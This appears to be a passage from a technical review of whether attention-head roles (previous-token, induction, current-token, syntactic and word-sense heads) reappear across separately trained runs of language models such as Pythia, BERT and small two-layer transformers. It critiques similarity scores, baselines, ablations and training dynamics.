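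These comparisons use one anchor run per configuration. The 49 best matches used to compute a head's score all involve that run, so an unusual anchor would affect all of them. Repeating the calculation with each run as the anchor would show how much the depth of the dip depends on the choice of anchor, and would need no further training.

Searching only the same layer misses a head that has moved up or down by one layer. Bali and colleagues therefore also looked for each head's best match across all layers of the other run and recorded the match's layer. The best matches for middle-layer heads were spread across layers, so some of the dip could come from roles that reappear at a different depth. In Trott's terms, this would be agreement in function without agreement in position. The scores from the two searches can't be compared directly, because the wider search includes every same-layer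 candidate plus many others and so can never score lower.

They also measured how much a head resembles the other heads in its own layer of the same run. The "commonness" of a head is its average similarity to the layer's $H$ heads:

$$K_i=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{j=1}^{H}\bar C_{ij}$$

Middle-layer heads had lower commonness than heads in early and late layers, so they were the most distinctive as well as the least stable. As written, the formula for commonness includes each head's similarity to itself, which is always 1. This adds 0.125 in a layer of 8 heads and about 0.06 in a layer of 16, so commonness can be compared between layers of the same model but not between models with different numbers of heads.

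Low stability and high distinctiveness are probably related. If all eight heads of layer 1 attended to the current token in every run, each would perfectly match all eight heads in any other run, and the layer would score 1.0 even though its heads had no distinct roles to reproduce. When a layer's heads differ from each other, each one needs a particular match in the other run. Layer 1's high score may therefore mean that the same set of distinct roles forms every time or that the layer's heads are nearly interchangeable. The score alone isn't enough to tell which is true or to identify any head's role.

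### How alike two unrelated heads can look

A score of 0.70 could be high or low, depending on what two heads with different roles would get. The figures below are calculated for idealised heads using the formula in step 1, not measured in real models.

| Two heads with different jobs | 5 tokens | 20 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token; current token | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Previous token; first token | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
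| Previous token; evenly over all permitted tokens | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| 70% on the first token and 30% on the previous one; 70% on the first token and 30% on the current one | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

In a GPT-style model the first token can attend only to itself, so the first row of the attention pattern is identical in every head. Two heads that agree nowhere else therefore still get a similarity score of $1/n$ on a prompt of $n$ tokens, if each head puts all of each token's attention on a single token. This score is 0.2 on a five-token prompt, but at most about 0.07 on Bali and colleagues' main prompts, the shortest of which have about 15 tokens.

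The test of length used 20 texts of 50 words, each cut to its first 5, 10, 20, 30 and 40 words. This is a sensible design because it keeps the content the same apart from the missing end. But the first three rows of the table show that unrelated heads become less similar as the prompt grows, so a drop in stability on longer prompts would not establish that the runs agree less about longer texts.

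The last row of the table is a bigger problem, because increasing the length hardly helps. Two heads that both send most of their attention to the first token look very similar whatever they do with the rest. Many real heads behave like this, including in GPT-2, and *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* estimates that more than 12 per cent of heads are inactive on average. Removing such heads in specific contexts kept accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, within 1 per cent of the original model's. Two inactive heads from different runs could thus match almost perfectly and raise the measured stability of their layer. Leaving out the first column and rescaling the remaining weights before computing the similarity would reduce this effect.

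Step 3 also allows several heads to have the same partner. Suppose the anchor's layer has two previous-token heads, while the other run's layer has one previous-token head and one induction head. Both anchor heads match the other run's previous-token head with a similarity of 1.0, so the layer scores 1.0, although the anchor has no induction head in that layer. If the other run is the anchor instead and its induction head has a best similarity of 0.2, the layer scores 0.6. The score therefore depends on which run is the anchor. Requiring each partner to be used only once would remove this asymmetry but would penalise a run in which two heads share one role.

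Searching for the best match also inflates the score, as it did for Gurnee and colleagues' neurons. Suppose the similarities between unrelated heads follow a bell curve with an average of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.10. The best of 8 candidates would then average about 0.54, the best of 16 about 0.58, and the best of the 64 heads in an 8-layer model about 0.63. Bali and colleagues found that the stability gap was modestly larger in models with 8 heads per layer than in otherwise comparable models with 16. The larger pool of candidates in the 16-head models would by itself produce some of that difference, because it raises the scores of the least stable layers.

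An attention pattern also describes only part of what a head does. Two heads could have identical induction patterns, and so a similarity score of 1.0, while one makes the attended token more likely to be predicted next and the other makes it less likely.

Bali and colleagues do use the heads' outputs in one analysis. For each head, they measured how far apart its outputs were on every pair of prompts, and drew a map that places heads with similar distances close together. Heads from all the configurations grouped by relative depth, which Bali and colleagues take to mean that depth influences a head's job more than the exact architecture does. The map doesn't pair individual heads, though, and the distances also depend on how large the outputs are. If outputs grow from layer to layer, that could explain some of the grouping.

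The choice of texts also limits the conclusions. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread on HeadVis, a tool for inspecting heads, cites earlier work in which heads behaved quite differently on broad samples of text than on particular datasets. A hundred short prompts may never activate a head that responds to, for example, closing brackets in long programs. That head might attend to the first token throughout and so match any other head that does the same.

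### A chance level for the best match

Bali and colleagues give no chance baseline, meaning the score that heads would reach if they had nothing in common beyond what the measure guarantees. Researchers who compare whole layers across models have worked out a way to get one. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), by Gröger, Wen and Brbić, concerns the idea that different models come to represent the world in similar ways. It recommends shuffling which input in one model goes with which input in the other and recomputing the similarity many times. The shuffled scores show how much similarity appears when the inputs do not correspond. From them the researcher takes a threshold $\tau$ that a shuffled score rarely exceeds and rescales the real score $S$, so that zero means no better than the threshold:

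$$S_{\mathrm{cal}}=\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{S-\tau}{1-\tau}\right)$$

A stability of 0.70 would become 0.63 with a threshold of 0.20, and 0.25 with a threshold of 0.60. A perfect score would stay at 1, so layer 1 would still score highest, but the size of the dip depends on the threshold, which nobody has published for these models.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) addresses studies that report the best of many comparisons. Such a study must also take the best comparison after every shuffle, and apply the same shuffle to all layers of a model. For heads, this would mean comparing the anchor head's pattern on one prompt with the candidates' patterns on a different prompt of the same length, keeping the best candidate and averaging as before. The shuffled scores then also include the inflation from a large pool of candidates, so the rescaling removes it.

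Shuffling the prompts would work poorly for heads that attend by position. A perfect previous-token head has the same pattern on every prompt of a given length, so its shuffled score would also be perfect, and a real match would get no credit. A better baseline for those heads would be the best match found among the heads of untrained models with the same architecture and random weights. With both baselines, a researcher could see how much of a head's score comes from position in the text, how much from the content and how much from the formula.

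### Query weights and weight decay

Bali and colleagues also looked for properties of the weights associated with instability. For each configuration, they computed the correlation across layers between stability and the average $\ell_2$ norm of the heads' query weights. A negative correlation means that layers with larger query weights tend to be less stable.

| Layers in the model | Configurations | Correlation between query-weight size and stability |
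|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | −1 in seven, +1 in one |
| 4 | 8 | −0.96 to −0.22 |
| 8 | 8 | −0.84 to −0.03 |
| 12 | 2 | −0.82 and −0.51 |

The 2-layer correlations are meaningless because a straight line always passes through two points, so they can only be +1 or −1. Correlations over four layers are nearly as uninformative. To be significant at the usual 5 per cent level, a correlation must exceed 0.95 in absolute value over four points and 0.71 over eight. Only four of the 18 values for the deeper models are individually significant. All 18 are negative, which is more persuasive, although the configurations are not independent evidence if query weights tend to be larger at depths where the heads are less stable for some other reason.

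Bali and colleagues also trained models with AdamW, which adds weight decay, shrinking every weight by a small fraction at each step to keep weights from growing large. Stability rose clearly in the 8-layer and 12-layer models with neurons and in all the models without neurons, but only slightly in the 2-layer and 4-layer models with neurons. The stability gap narrowed, while the positions of the most and least stable layers did not change significantly. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, stayed nearly the same. AdamW also made the heads' outputs smaller, and Bali and colleagues conclude that controlling the growth of weights makes runs more alike.

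For the 12-layer models, the comparison between Adam and AdamW changes the learning rate as well as weight decay. The training settings list a learning rate of 0.00005 for Adam and 0.0001 for AdamW. The smaller models used 0.0001 with both optimisers, so the 8-layer results, which also come from 50 runs, are better evidence for the effect of weight decay.

Weight decay might make runs more similar by erasing some of the differences between their starting weights, though Bali and colleagues did not test this. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay of 0.1, AdamW multiplies every weight by 0.99999 at each step, in addition to applying the gradient update. If the sequences fill their 1,024 tokens, training on 2 billion tokens takes about 390,000 steps, which would shrink a weight that received no gradient updates to about 2 per cent of its starting value. Plain Adam would leave that weight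 unchanged.

Smaller weights could also raise the similarity score without making the heads agree. Halving the query weights halves the attention scores, so the softmax produces flatter patterns. For example, if one head gives two tokens scores of 2 and 0 and another gives them 0 and 2, their attention splits about 88 to 12 and 12 to 88, and the similarity is 0.27. If the scores are halved, the splits become 73 to 27 and 27 to 73, and the similarity rises to 0.65, although the heads still prefer different tokens. This effect could explain part of the link between query weights and instability, and part of AdamW's advantage. Calculating a chance baseline separately for each optimiser would help check this, because flatter patterns also raise the shuffled scores.

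### Are the unstable heads the important ones?

A dip in stability would matter little to someone studying circuits if the unstable heads did nothing. Bali and colleagues therefore ablated each head of the anchor run in turn by setting its output to zero. They defined its importance as the resulting rise in perplexity on the 100 prompts,

$$\Delta\mathrm{PPL}_i=\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{ablated}}(i)-\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{baseline}},$$

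and computed the correlation between importance and stability within each layer. A negative correlation means that removing an unstable head does more damage than removing a stable one.

The paper describes the correlations in single layers as small and somewhat noisy, with a negative trend overall. The abstract makes the stronger claim that unstable heads in deeper layers become more important than other heads in the same layer. The summary for general readers on the ICML 2026 conference page limits this to some deeper layers, which fits the data better. With only eight heads in a layer, a correlation must exceed about 0.71 in magnitude before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so the claim depends on the trend across many layers and configurations, not on the small correlations in individual layers.

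Inactive heads could also explain this trend. A head that sends nearly all its attention to the first token usually has a close match in another run, and removing it does little damage. A few such heads in each layer would produce a negative correlation between stability and importance, even if all the working heads were equally stable. Bali and colleagues conclude that the components most critical for performance may be the hardest to find again in a retrained model. Supporting that conclusion would require showing that the correlation stays negative when inactive heads are excluded.

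The importance scores also come from a single run. They measure how much the anchor model depends on an unstable head, but not whether the other runs perform the same function with a different attention pattern, spread it across several heads, or lack it.

### Agreement in the sum of the heads

If the heads differ so much, it may seem surprising that retrained models predict text almost equally well. Bali and colleagues looked for the common ground in the residual stream. They recorded the stream after each layer's attention heads had added their output, and compared runs using centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each run, this method builds a table of how similar the vectors for every two inputs are, and then measures how well the tables of the two runs agree:

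$$\mathrm{CKA}(K,L)=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(K'L')}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(K'K')\,\mathrm{tr}(L'L')}}$$

Here $K$ and $L$ are the two tables, $K'$ and $L'$ are the same tables after subtracting row and column averages, and $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Rotating all the vectors of a run leaves its table unchanged, so the method doesn't require matching heads or directions. The residual stream was more similar across runs than the heads were in every configuration, and the choice of optimiser made no major difference.

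However, CKA values and best-match cosines are on different scales, so a higher number on one does not prove greater agreement than a lower number on the other. Each should be compared with its own chance level. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* reports that similarity scores for layers can be inflated when there are few inputs and the vectors are long. This would apply to a hundred prompts and vectors of 512 numbers if each prompt contributes one vector. The residual stream also starts with the identity of the tokens, and later layers add to it without fully erasing that information. Even two untrained models would probably each give similar vectors to prompts with similar words, so part of the agreement may not come from what the runs learned.

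A more careful comparison of attention totals points in the same direction. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, start from the view that the heads of different models have no correspondence, and add up the attention of all heads. For each token $t$ of a text they compute

$$a_t\;\propto\;\sum_{h}\sum_{s}A_h(s,t)\,w_{h,t},$$

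where $A_h(s,t)$ is the attention that head $h$ pays from token $s$ to token $t$, and $w_{h,t}$ is the size of what the head writes when it copies from $t$. The result is a profile of how heavily the whole model draws on each token. An inactive head that attends to the first token but writes almost nothing hardly counts.

They then remove the part of the profile that depends only on position in the text and compare models by rank correlation, which measures how similarly two models order the tokens. Across 67 language models and 850 documents, each model's profile correlated at 0.87 on average with the consensus of the others. The correlation with the consensus for a different document was 0.02, which shows that the agreement depends on the text itself. The best-match score lacks this kind of baseline. Ten runs of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model that differ only in their seed give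 a ceiling for how closely separately trained models can agree on this measure.

Two runs can give each token the same total attention even when their individual heads don't match. Suppose that, from some position, one head of run A attends only to token 2 and another attends only to token 3, while two heads in run B each split their attention evenly between the two tokens. The best match for either head of run A scores 0.71, close to the figure for layer 5 of the 8-layer model. Yet each token receives the same total attention in both runs. If all four heads copy information in the same way, the two layers also write the same thing to the residual stream.

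Maiorca and colleagues also measured each head's share of the model's total. To compare models, they sorted the heads into ten groups by relative depth. Within one model, the shares computed on two halves of the documents correlated at 0.99. Between models of different architectures, the correlation was only 0.37. The division of attention among heads is therefore stable within a model but does not carry over to unrelated ones. Because the models compared differ in design and training data, the comparison can't show how much of the difference a new seed would cause.

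They explain the agreement in total attention by proving that if two models give nearly the same predictions, and still do when the input changes slightly, then under some smoothness assumptions they also depend on each input token to a similar degree. The proof doesn't cover attention itself, which is linked to this dependence by an observed correlation of about 0.64 in one model of roughly half a billion parameters, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Mamba and RWKV-4, language models without attention heads, depend on much the same tokens as transformers do. Agreement in total attention therefore seems to follow largely from the text and from good prediction, and two runs can reach it through quite different circuits.

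## Previous-token, induction and other known heads across seeds

Matching attention patterns shows how closely a head resembles a head in another run, but not what either head does. The alternative is to choose a role first, write a test for it and apply the test to every head in every run. This shows how many heads in each run have that role and which layers they are in. It only works for roles that somebody has already described, so it can leave many heads unexplained.

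### Previous-token heads in the Pythia models

Trott looked for previous-token heads in nine seeds each of the Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. He fed each model sentences from ten English stories of about 1,000 words each and averaged the share of attention each head gave to the preceding token. He did this for 16 snapshots per run and tracked the highest average of any head in the model.

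At all four sizes, this highest score began to climb around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens of training. A single smooth curve fitted to all sizes and seeds accounted for 95 per cent of the variation, and on that curve the climb began between steps 512 and 2,000. For the 14-million-parameter models, Trott also plotted each story separately, and the curves were nearly identical.

He then correlated the curves of every pair of runs. Pairs of the same size averaged 0.99, and pairs of different sizes averaged 0.95. If two runs' scores each jumped once from low to high, one at the twelfth of 16 snapshots and the other at the thirteenth, their correlation would be 0.86. An average of 0.99 therefore suggests that seeds of the same size nearly always rise at the same snapshot. But there is no snapshot between steps 512 and 1,000, so heads that formed at steps 550 and 950 would seem to form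 together. Correlation also doesn't depend on the height of the curves, so two runs whose scores peak at 0.5 and 0.9 can correlate perfectly.

In larger models, the previous-token score began to rise slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak. Part of the higher peak may reflect the number of heads, which is 24 in the smallest model and 384 in the 410-million-parameter model. The highest of 384 scores tends to exceed the highest of 24 even if scores in both models have the same distribution. If that distribution were a bell curve, the difference would be about one standard deviation. The pooled results at 410 million parameters can't show whether the two outlier runs, seeds 3 and 4, developed normal previous-token heads.

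The layer where previous-token heads formed varied more across seeds than when they formed. The smallest model has six layers of four heads each, as Trott notes in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, a plain-language account of the same work. Its previous-token heads tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. Across the four model sizes, there was some sign of a peak in the middle layers, but the exact layer differed considerably between runs.

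The layer results also depend on how the score is calculated. They changed when Trott divided each head's attention to the previous token by its attention to the current token, while the timing results stayed the same.

His plot of the smallest models marks the level three standard deviations above the average of a run's 24 heads. Counting only the heads above that level would miss some previous-token heads, because high scores raise both the average and the standard deviation. If two heads had the same high score and the other 22 the same low score, the two would lie 3.3 standard deviations above the average and be counted. If three heads shared the high score, they would lie only 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and the run would appear to have no previous-token head.

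### Head types in four two-layer models

Counting heads is easier in a model small enough that every head can be examined. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer, attention-only transformer with eight heads per layer on part of the Pile, then trained three more in the same way from different seeds.

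They sorted the heads into four types. Two are the previous-token and induction heads described earlier. Current-token heads attend almost entirely to the token they are reading from. The remaining heads are multigram heads, which help complete common token sequences, sometimes with gaps, such as "prevent ... from" or an opening and closing bracket.

For the original run, Wang and colleagues checked the types against what each head contributes to the model's predictions. They replaced a head's output with its average value, found the 1,000 tokens whose predictions worsened most, and looked for a pattern among them. For one head in the second layer, 98 per cent of these tokens completed a pair, such as brackets or quotation marks.

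They also asked whether the types could be recognised from how each head develops during training. For this they used the local learning coefficient, which measures how precisely a model's weights must be set to keep the loss low. They refined it by varying the weights of one head while holding all the others fixed. Let $V(t)$ be the volume of settings of the head's weights, close to the trained ones, that change the loss by less than $t$. The coefficient is

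$$\lambda=-\lim_{t\to 0}\,\log_2\frac{V(t/2)}{V(t)}.$$

If a head has a single weight $w$ whose best value is 0 and the loss rises as $w^2$, the settings that keep the loss below $t$ run from $-\sqrt{t}$ to $\sqrt{t}$. Halving $t$ shrinks this range by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, so $\lambda$ is 1/2. If the loss rises as $w^4$, the range shrinks by a factor of only $2^{1/4}$, and $\lambda$ is 1/4. A weight that has no effect on the loss contributes 0. A head with a low $\lambda$ works about equally well over a wide range of settings, while the weights of a head with a high $\lambda$ hold a lot of specific information.

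Nobody can compute this volume directly for a head with thousands of weights, so Wang and colleagues estimate it. They let the head's weights wander at random near their trained values $w^*$ and measure how much the loss $\ell$ rises on average:

$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[\ell(w)]-\ell(w^*)\bigr).$$

Here $n\beta$ is a constant that they set to 30, so an average rise of 0.1 gives an estimate of 3. They caution that nobody knows the true values for transformers, and they trust the method's ranking of the heads more than the numbers.

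Repeating the estimate throughout training gives each head a curve. In the original run, heads of the same type had similarly shaped curves. In the second layer, the induction heads ended with lower values than most of the multigram heads, and multigram heads that had memorised more sequences tended to end with higher values.

Wang and colleagues then used the groups they had fitted to the original run's curves to sort the heads of the three new runs. The groups mostly matched the head types, with exceptions in the first layer, where the method placed a previous-token head with the current-token head in seed 2 and failed to separate the current-token head from the others in seed 3. The types therefore seem to differ in how they develop as well as in where they attend, and these differences recur across seeds.

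The table shows which heads had each role. The numbers are labels from 0 to 7 within a layer.

| Run | Current-token (first layer) | Previous-token (first layer) | Induction (second layer) | Remaining heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | head 5 | heads 1 and 4 | heads 6 and 7 | 11 |
| Seed 2 | head 6 | head 1 | head 0 | 13 |
| Seed 3 | head 2 | head 4 | head 6 | 13 |
| Seed 4 | head 6 | heads 0 and 3 | heads 1 and 3 | 11 |

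Each of the four runs has one current-token head, one or two previous-token heads, and the same number of induction heads as previous-token heads. If the numbers of previous-token and induction heads were each independently one or two with equal probability, they would match in all four runs one time in 16, so the match could be chance.

Each role also appears in the same layer every time. The induction circuit spans two layers, so in a two-layer model the previous-token head has to be in the first and the induction head in the second. Their consistent placement doesn't tell us where they would form in a 12-layer model. The current-token head could have formed in either layer, but it formed in the first all four times.

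The last column gives little detail because Wang and colleagues use "multigram" for every head that fits none of the other types. For the new seeds, they say only that the remaining heads seem to be of this kind. In the original run, these 11 heads had quite different specialities. One completed phrases about time ending in "ago", and another helped with phrases common in news reports. Wang and colleagues compare the seeds only by broad type, so their results don't show whether each run has, for example, a head that closes brackets.

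The two induction heads in the original run also differed. One contributed more to predicting code and formed several thousand steps after the other. In a run with a single induction head, that head might handle both code and other text, or the model might predict repeated code less well.

Heads also developed these roles differently across runs. In the original run, the learning coefficient of the whole model fell during the stage when previous-token heads developed. Some of the new runs had no such stage, but they also ended up with previous-token heads.

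### Heads that help to settle a word's meaning

In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) studied a role closer to everyday language use, telling apart the meanings of an ambiguous noun. "Lamb" means an animal in "friendly lamb" and a meat in "marinated lamb", so a model has to use the adjective to tell which is meant. They took 504 pairs of sentences containing ambiguous nouns, with people's ratings of how related the two meanings were. For each pair, they measured the distance between the model's two vectors for the noun. They calculated $R^2$, the share of the variation in the ratings that these distances explain.

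$R^2$ reached 0.15 in the standard release of the 14-million-parameter Pythia model and 0.52 in the 410-million-parameter model, compared with 0.64 for agreement among people. The smallest model therefore captures only a little of what people know about these words, which matters when interpreting its heads.

To find the heads involved, Rivière and Trott measured each head's attention from the noun to the adjective. In the smallest model, head 2 of layer 3 gave the adjective 76 per cent of its attention on average. Both $R^2$ and this head's attention to the adjective rose sharply between about steps 1,000 and 2,000.

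They repeated these measurements on nine more seeds of the smallest model, using all 154 snapshots of each. The final $R^2$ varied, but every seed showed sharp changes at similar steps. Attention to the adjective changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The head that attended most to the adjective was in layer 3 in about half of the seeds and in layer 4 in the others.

Rivière and Trott take this as a sign that different mechanisms may support the same ability in different runs. A shift of one layer is weak evidence for that, since a head can do the same job in either layer. The head's position is also fairly predictable in this model. If each seed had placed the head in one of the six layers at random, all nine would have landed in layers 3 and 4 only about once in 20,000 tries.

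Rivière and Trott describe the runs as differing only in their initial weights, but the PolyPythia seeds also change the data order, and that could just as well have changed the head's location.

It isn't clear that these heads have a distinct role. In every test sentence, the adjective comes directly before the noun, so an ordinary previous-token head would score very highly. Trott found that the previous-token heads in the same nine seeds also tended to form in layer 3 or 4, so the two studies may have found the same heads.

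Rivière and Trott ran tests that can separate the two roles, but only on the standard release. When they inserted words between the adjective and the noun, as in "friendly kind of lamb", head 2 of layer 3 attended mainly to "of". Head 1 of the same layer still attended to the adjective. Neither head generalised well when a verb determined the noun's meaning instead, as in "swung the bat". In those sentences, the heads that attended to the verb were mostly in layer 6.

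By the end of training, though, head 2 still attended to these adjectives significantly more than to preceding tokens in general, so it is not purely a previous-token head. Running the "kind of" test on the other seeds would show whether each has a counterpart to head 1 as well as to head 2, and would require no new training.

Rivière and Trott also tested all nine seeds on word order, comparing the probability that the model assigned to a phrase such as "wooden beam" with that of "beam wooden". Performance jumped at about steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000 in every seed, and performance on the task predicted changes in $R^2$ much better than the training step did. This supports the idea that the models were learning how adjectives and nouns combine at that time, but it doesn't show that the heads caused the improvement, because much else changes then too.

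### Syntactic heads in BERT

Some of the best-known head roles involve grammar. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) describes heads in BERT that specialise in particular grammatical relations, and one that is fairly good at linking expressions that refer to the same thing. *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?* (Htut, Phang and Bordia, 2019) also reports heads that picked out certain relations significantly better than simple baselines, but no single head that recovered the structure of a whole sentence much better than a trivial rule.

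The 25 MultiBERTs would be well suited to checking whether these heads reappear across seeds, but few if any published studies seem to have looked for syntactic heads in them. The findings about BERT's heads come from one or a few released models, so it is unclear which findings would hold for another seed.

Researchers comparing heads across seeds would have to decide what counts as finding a role, since a role may be split between heads. In *Universal Dependencies according to BERT* (2020), two heads share the relation between an adjective and its noun. A head in layer 3 finds the noun when it is at most two positions away, and one in layer 7 finds it when it is further away.

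Suppose that 80 of 100 adjectives in a test set are close to their nouns and 20 are further away. In this run, one of the two heads would find the 80 close nouns and the other would find the remaining 20. In another run, a single head might find all 100. A researcher who required a head to find at least 85 would conclude that only the second run had learned the relation, although the heads in both runs cover it completely. A fairer comparison would measure how well a small group of heads covers the relation in each run and report how many heads it takes. The 2020 work combines heads in this way, though not across seeds.

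A seed study would also need a baseline. *What Does BERT Look At?* uses a BERT with trained word and position vectors but random weights everywhere else as its baseline. Attention in this model reflects word identity and position but nothing the heads have learned. If a head in each MultiBERT found the same relation more reliably than its random counterpart, that would be good evidence that the role recurs across seeds.

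### What a label establishes

An attention head's label can depend on the inputs used to measure it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) labelled heads by their attention statistics, such as how much they attend to the previous token, and found that the labels agreed for only 77 to 87 per cent of heads when the same model was given different inputs. If the 24 heads of the smallest Pythia model were equally unstable, three to six of them would change labels between sets of prompts. Heads near the boundary between two types probably account for many of these changes, and a head with a previous-token score of 0.9 is unlikely to lose its label. Still, a study that finds different labels in two seeds should first measure how often labels change within one seed when the inputs change.

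Head labels also depend on the definition of each role. The researchers' standard induction score measured attention to the previous occurrence of the current token. Measuring attention to the position of the answer instead, which is where the induction heads in the earlier example attend, changed the label of about 13 per cent of heads. Two studies of the same runs could therefore report different numbers of induction heads just by using different scores.

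A head that attends to the right place may still not do the expected job with what it reads. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) describes a search for training examples that help an induction head form. A score that measured only whether the head attended to the right position did worse at finding them than a score for the whole head, which also accounted for what the head copies. The researchers concluded that attending to the right position is not enough to capture an induction head's behaviour.

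A model can also have a head but make little use of it. Htut and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MNLI, the sentence-implication task that McCoy and colleagues used, and found that this did not substantially change the grammatical relations they could extract from its attention. If the same is true of McCoy and colleagues' 100 copies, the copies that failed on the misleading sentences and those that did fairly well had similar syntactic attention but differed in how they used the information.

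In the standard release of the smallest Pythia model, Rivière and Trott tested the function of heads 1 and 2 in layer 3 by setting their query and key weights to zero, separately and together. This makes a head spread its attention evenly over all permitted tokens while still copying from them, so the ablation tests the attention pattern itself. The share of the original $R^2$ that survived was 21 percentage points lower than when they ablated two other heads in that layer the same way. In the 410-million-parameter model, the corresponding difference for six selected heads was less than one point. They did not repeat the ablations on the other seeds, so we know that the two heads matter in one run and that heads with a similar pattern exist in nine more.

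Showing what Trott's previous-token heads do would also require removing the head in each run and checking whether the models lose the same ability. For their original run, Wang and colleagues used a largely automatic procedure to find the predictions that worsen most without a given head. The same procedure could be applied to their three other seeds.

### Which roles to expect in a new run

Previous-token heads have the strongest evidence of recurring across seeds. All 36 of Trott's runs and all four of Wang and colleagues' runs seem to develop one. If one run in ten lacked such a head, all 40 would have one only about 1.5 per cent of the time. Gurnee and colleagues also found previous-token neurons in five GPT-2 models, which is consistent with this.

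There is much less retraining evidence for induction heads and current-token heads, since it comes from four small models. If only half of all runs developed an induction head, all four would still have one about 6 per cent of the time. Such a high failure rate is unlikely, because earlier work that Trott reviews found induction heads in models of many sizes. For current-token heads, most of the evidence comes from these four runs.

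In the two-layer models, one or two heads fill each of the previous-token and induction roles. These counts may not hold for larger models, where Trott compared timing using only the strongest head at each snapshot. When retraining the smallest Pythia model, it makes sense to search layers 3 and 4 first, then check the other layers before concluding that the head is missing.

The evidence for more specialised roles, such as closing brackets, handling repeated code or linking an adjective to a distant noun, comes almost entirely from single runs. A researcher who needs one of these heads in a retrained model should expect to search for it again and test what it does.

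## How training decides which head takes a role

In the four two-layer models that Wang, Hoogland and colleagues trained, every run developed an induction head in the second layer, but it was head 0 in one run and head 6 in another. Training can explain why the same role appears in every run but in different heads. The loss falls when any head learns to continue a repeated sequence, so training favours the role. No head number has an advantage, but in each run the random starting weights may leave one head slightly closer to the role than the others. If training enlarges that difference, that head learns the role first, and little error remains for the others to correct.

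Testing this account requires tracking individual heads. An experiment that records only when the best induction head appears gives the same result whichever head it is, so agreement on timing is not evidence about which head takes the role.

### Eight heads learning one task

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer, attention-only transformer with eight heads per layer on a small matching task. Each sequence contains an image, its label, a second image, its label, and then a repeat of one of the two images. The model has to give the repeated image's label, so with letters for images, the answer to "A 0 B 1 A" is 0. The task uses 50 handwritten characters as images and five labels, and it pairs them afresh in every sequence, so memorising that A goes with 0 doesn't help. The model must find the earlier A and copy the label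 after it, as an induction head does.

For each second-layer head, Singh and colleagues measured induction strength, the attention that the final image gives to the correct label minus the attention it gives to the wrong one. If these are 0.90 and 0.05, the head's induction strength is 0.85.

Early in training, the model split its prediction about equally between the two labels in the sequence, which gives 50 per cent accuracy. The loss plateaued and then fell abruptly, and accuracy reached 99.99 per cent. Induction strength rose at the same time. All eight heads showed some induction behaviour, but head 3's induction strength rose first and ended up highest.

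Head 3 was the main induction head in the trained model, but several weaker heads could make up for its loss. When Singh and colleagues kept one second-layer head and removed the other seven, head 3 alone reached 98 per cent accuracy and head 2 alone reached 75 per cent. Removing only head 3 lowered accuracy by just a point or two, to about 98 per cent, and removing any other single head made almost no difference.

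### How a small head start can grow

Singh and colleagues divide the induction circuit into three parts: copying information about the previous token in the first layer, matching the current image to the earlier one, and copying the label to the output. They found these parts by forcing some to work perfectly throughout training and watching the model learn the rest. The loss fell smoothly from the start when only one part was left to learn, but plateaued and then dropped suddenly when all three were. They reproduce this with a toy model that multiplies three learned quantities, where improving one has little effect while the other two are close to zero.

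The toy model describes a single circuit, but it extends easily to heads that compete. Suppose that each head $h$ has three parts of equal size $x_h$, so that it contributes $x_h^3$, and that the task is complete when the contributions add up to 1. Training by gradient descent on the squared error then gives

$$\frac{dx_h}{dt}=\Bigl(1-\sum_k x_k^3\Bigr)\,x_h^{2}.$$

The factor $x_h^2$ makes a head that is already ahead improve faster. The factor in brackets is the remaining error, which is the same for all heads. It shrinks to zero as the model solves the task, so the slower heads stop where they are.

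The table shows two heads whose parts start at 0.11 and 0.10. It also shows the result for circuits with one or two parts, where the equation's exponents are correspondingly lower.

| Parts that each head must develop | Shares of the joint contribution at the start (%) | Shares at the end (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 and 48 | 50.5 and 49.5 |
| 2 | 55 and 45 | 55 and 45 |
| 3 | 57 and 43 | 87 and 13 |

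In the toy model, a 10 per cent head start almost disappears, persists or becomes decisive, depending on how many parts have to develop together. Real heads can also share parts. In Singh and colleagues' model, three first-layer heads attended to the previous token, and some of them fed their output to several induction heads at once. If all the induction heads shared the previous-token part completely, each would have only two parts of its own, and the calculation would preserve the head start without enlarging it. The toy model therefore shows how a small difference could grow, but not how much it does grow in a transformer.

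### Training with one head at a time

If the weaker heads are weak only because other heads learned the task first, each should be able to learn it alone. Singh and colleagues tested this by training the model once for each of its eight second-layer heads, always from the same starting weights, with the other seven switched off throughout training. Every head learned the task almost perfectly, though more slowly than the full model did.

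Head 3 also learned fastest on its own, as expected if its starting weights gave it an advantage. The other heads did not learn in the same order alone as they did in the full model. Head 1 was the second to emerge in the full model and became the second strongest, but it was the third slowest when trained alone. Singh and colleagues then trained head 3 together with each of the other heads in turn. The loss curves came close to that of the full model, but the order still did not match. A head's starting weights may help it emerge first, but how the other heads develop also depends on which heads are already working.

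The evidence that later heads fill in what earlier ones leave undone is mixed. On its own, head 3 gave the wrong answer to 1,553 of the 78,400 training sequences. If the other heads had specialised in its mistakes, they should have done better than usual on those sequences, but they mostly did worse, which suggests that the sequences were just harder.

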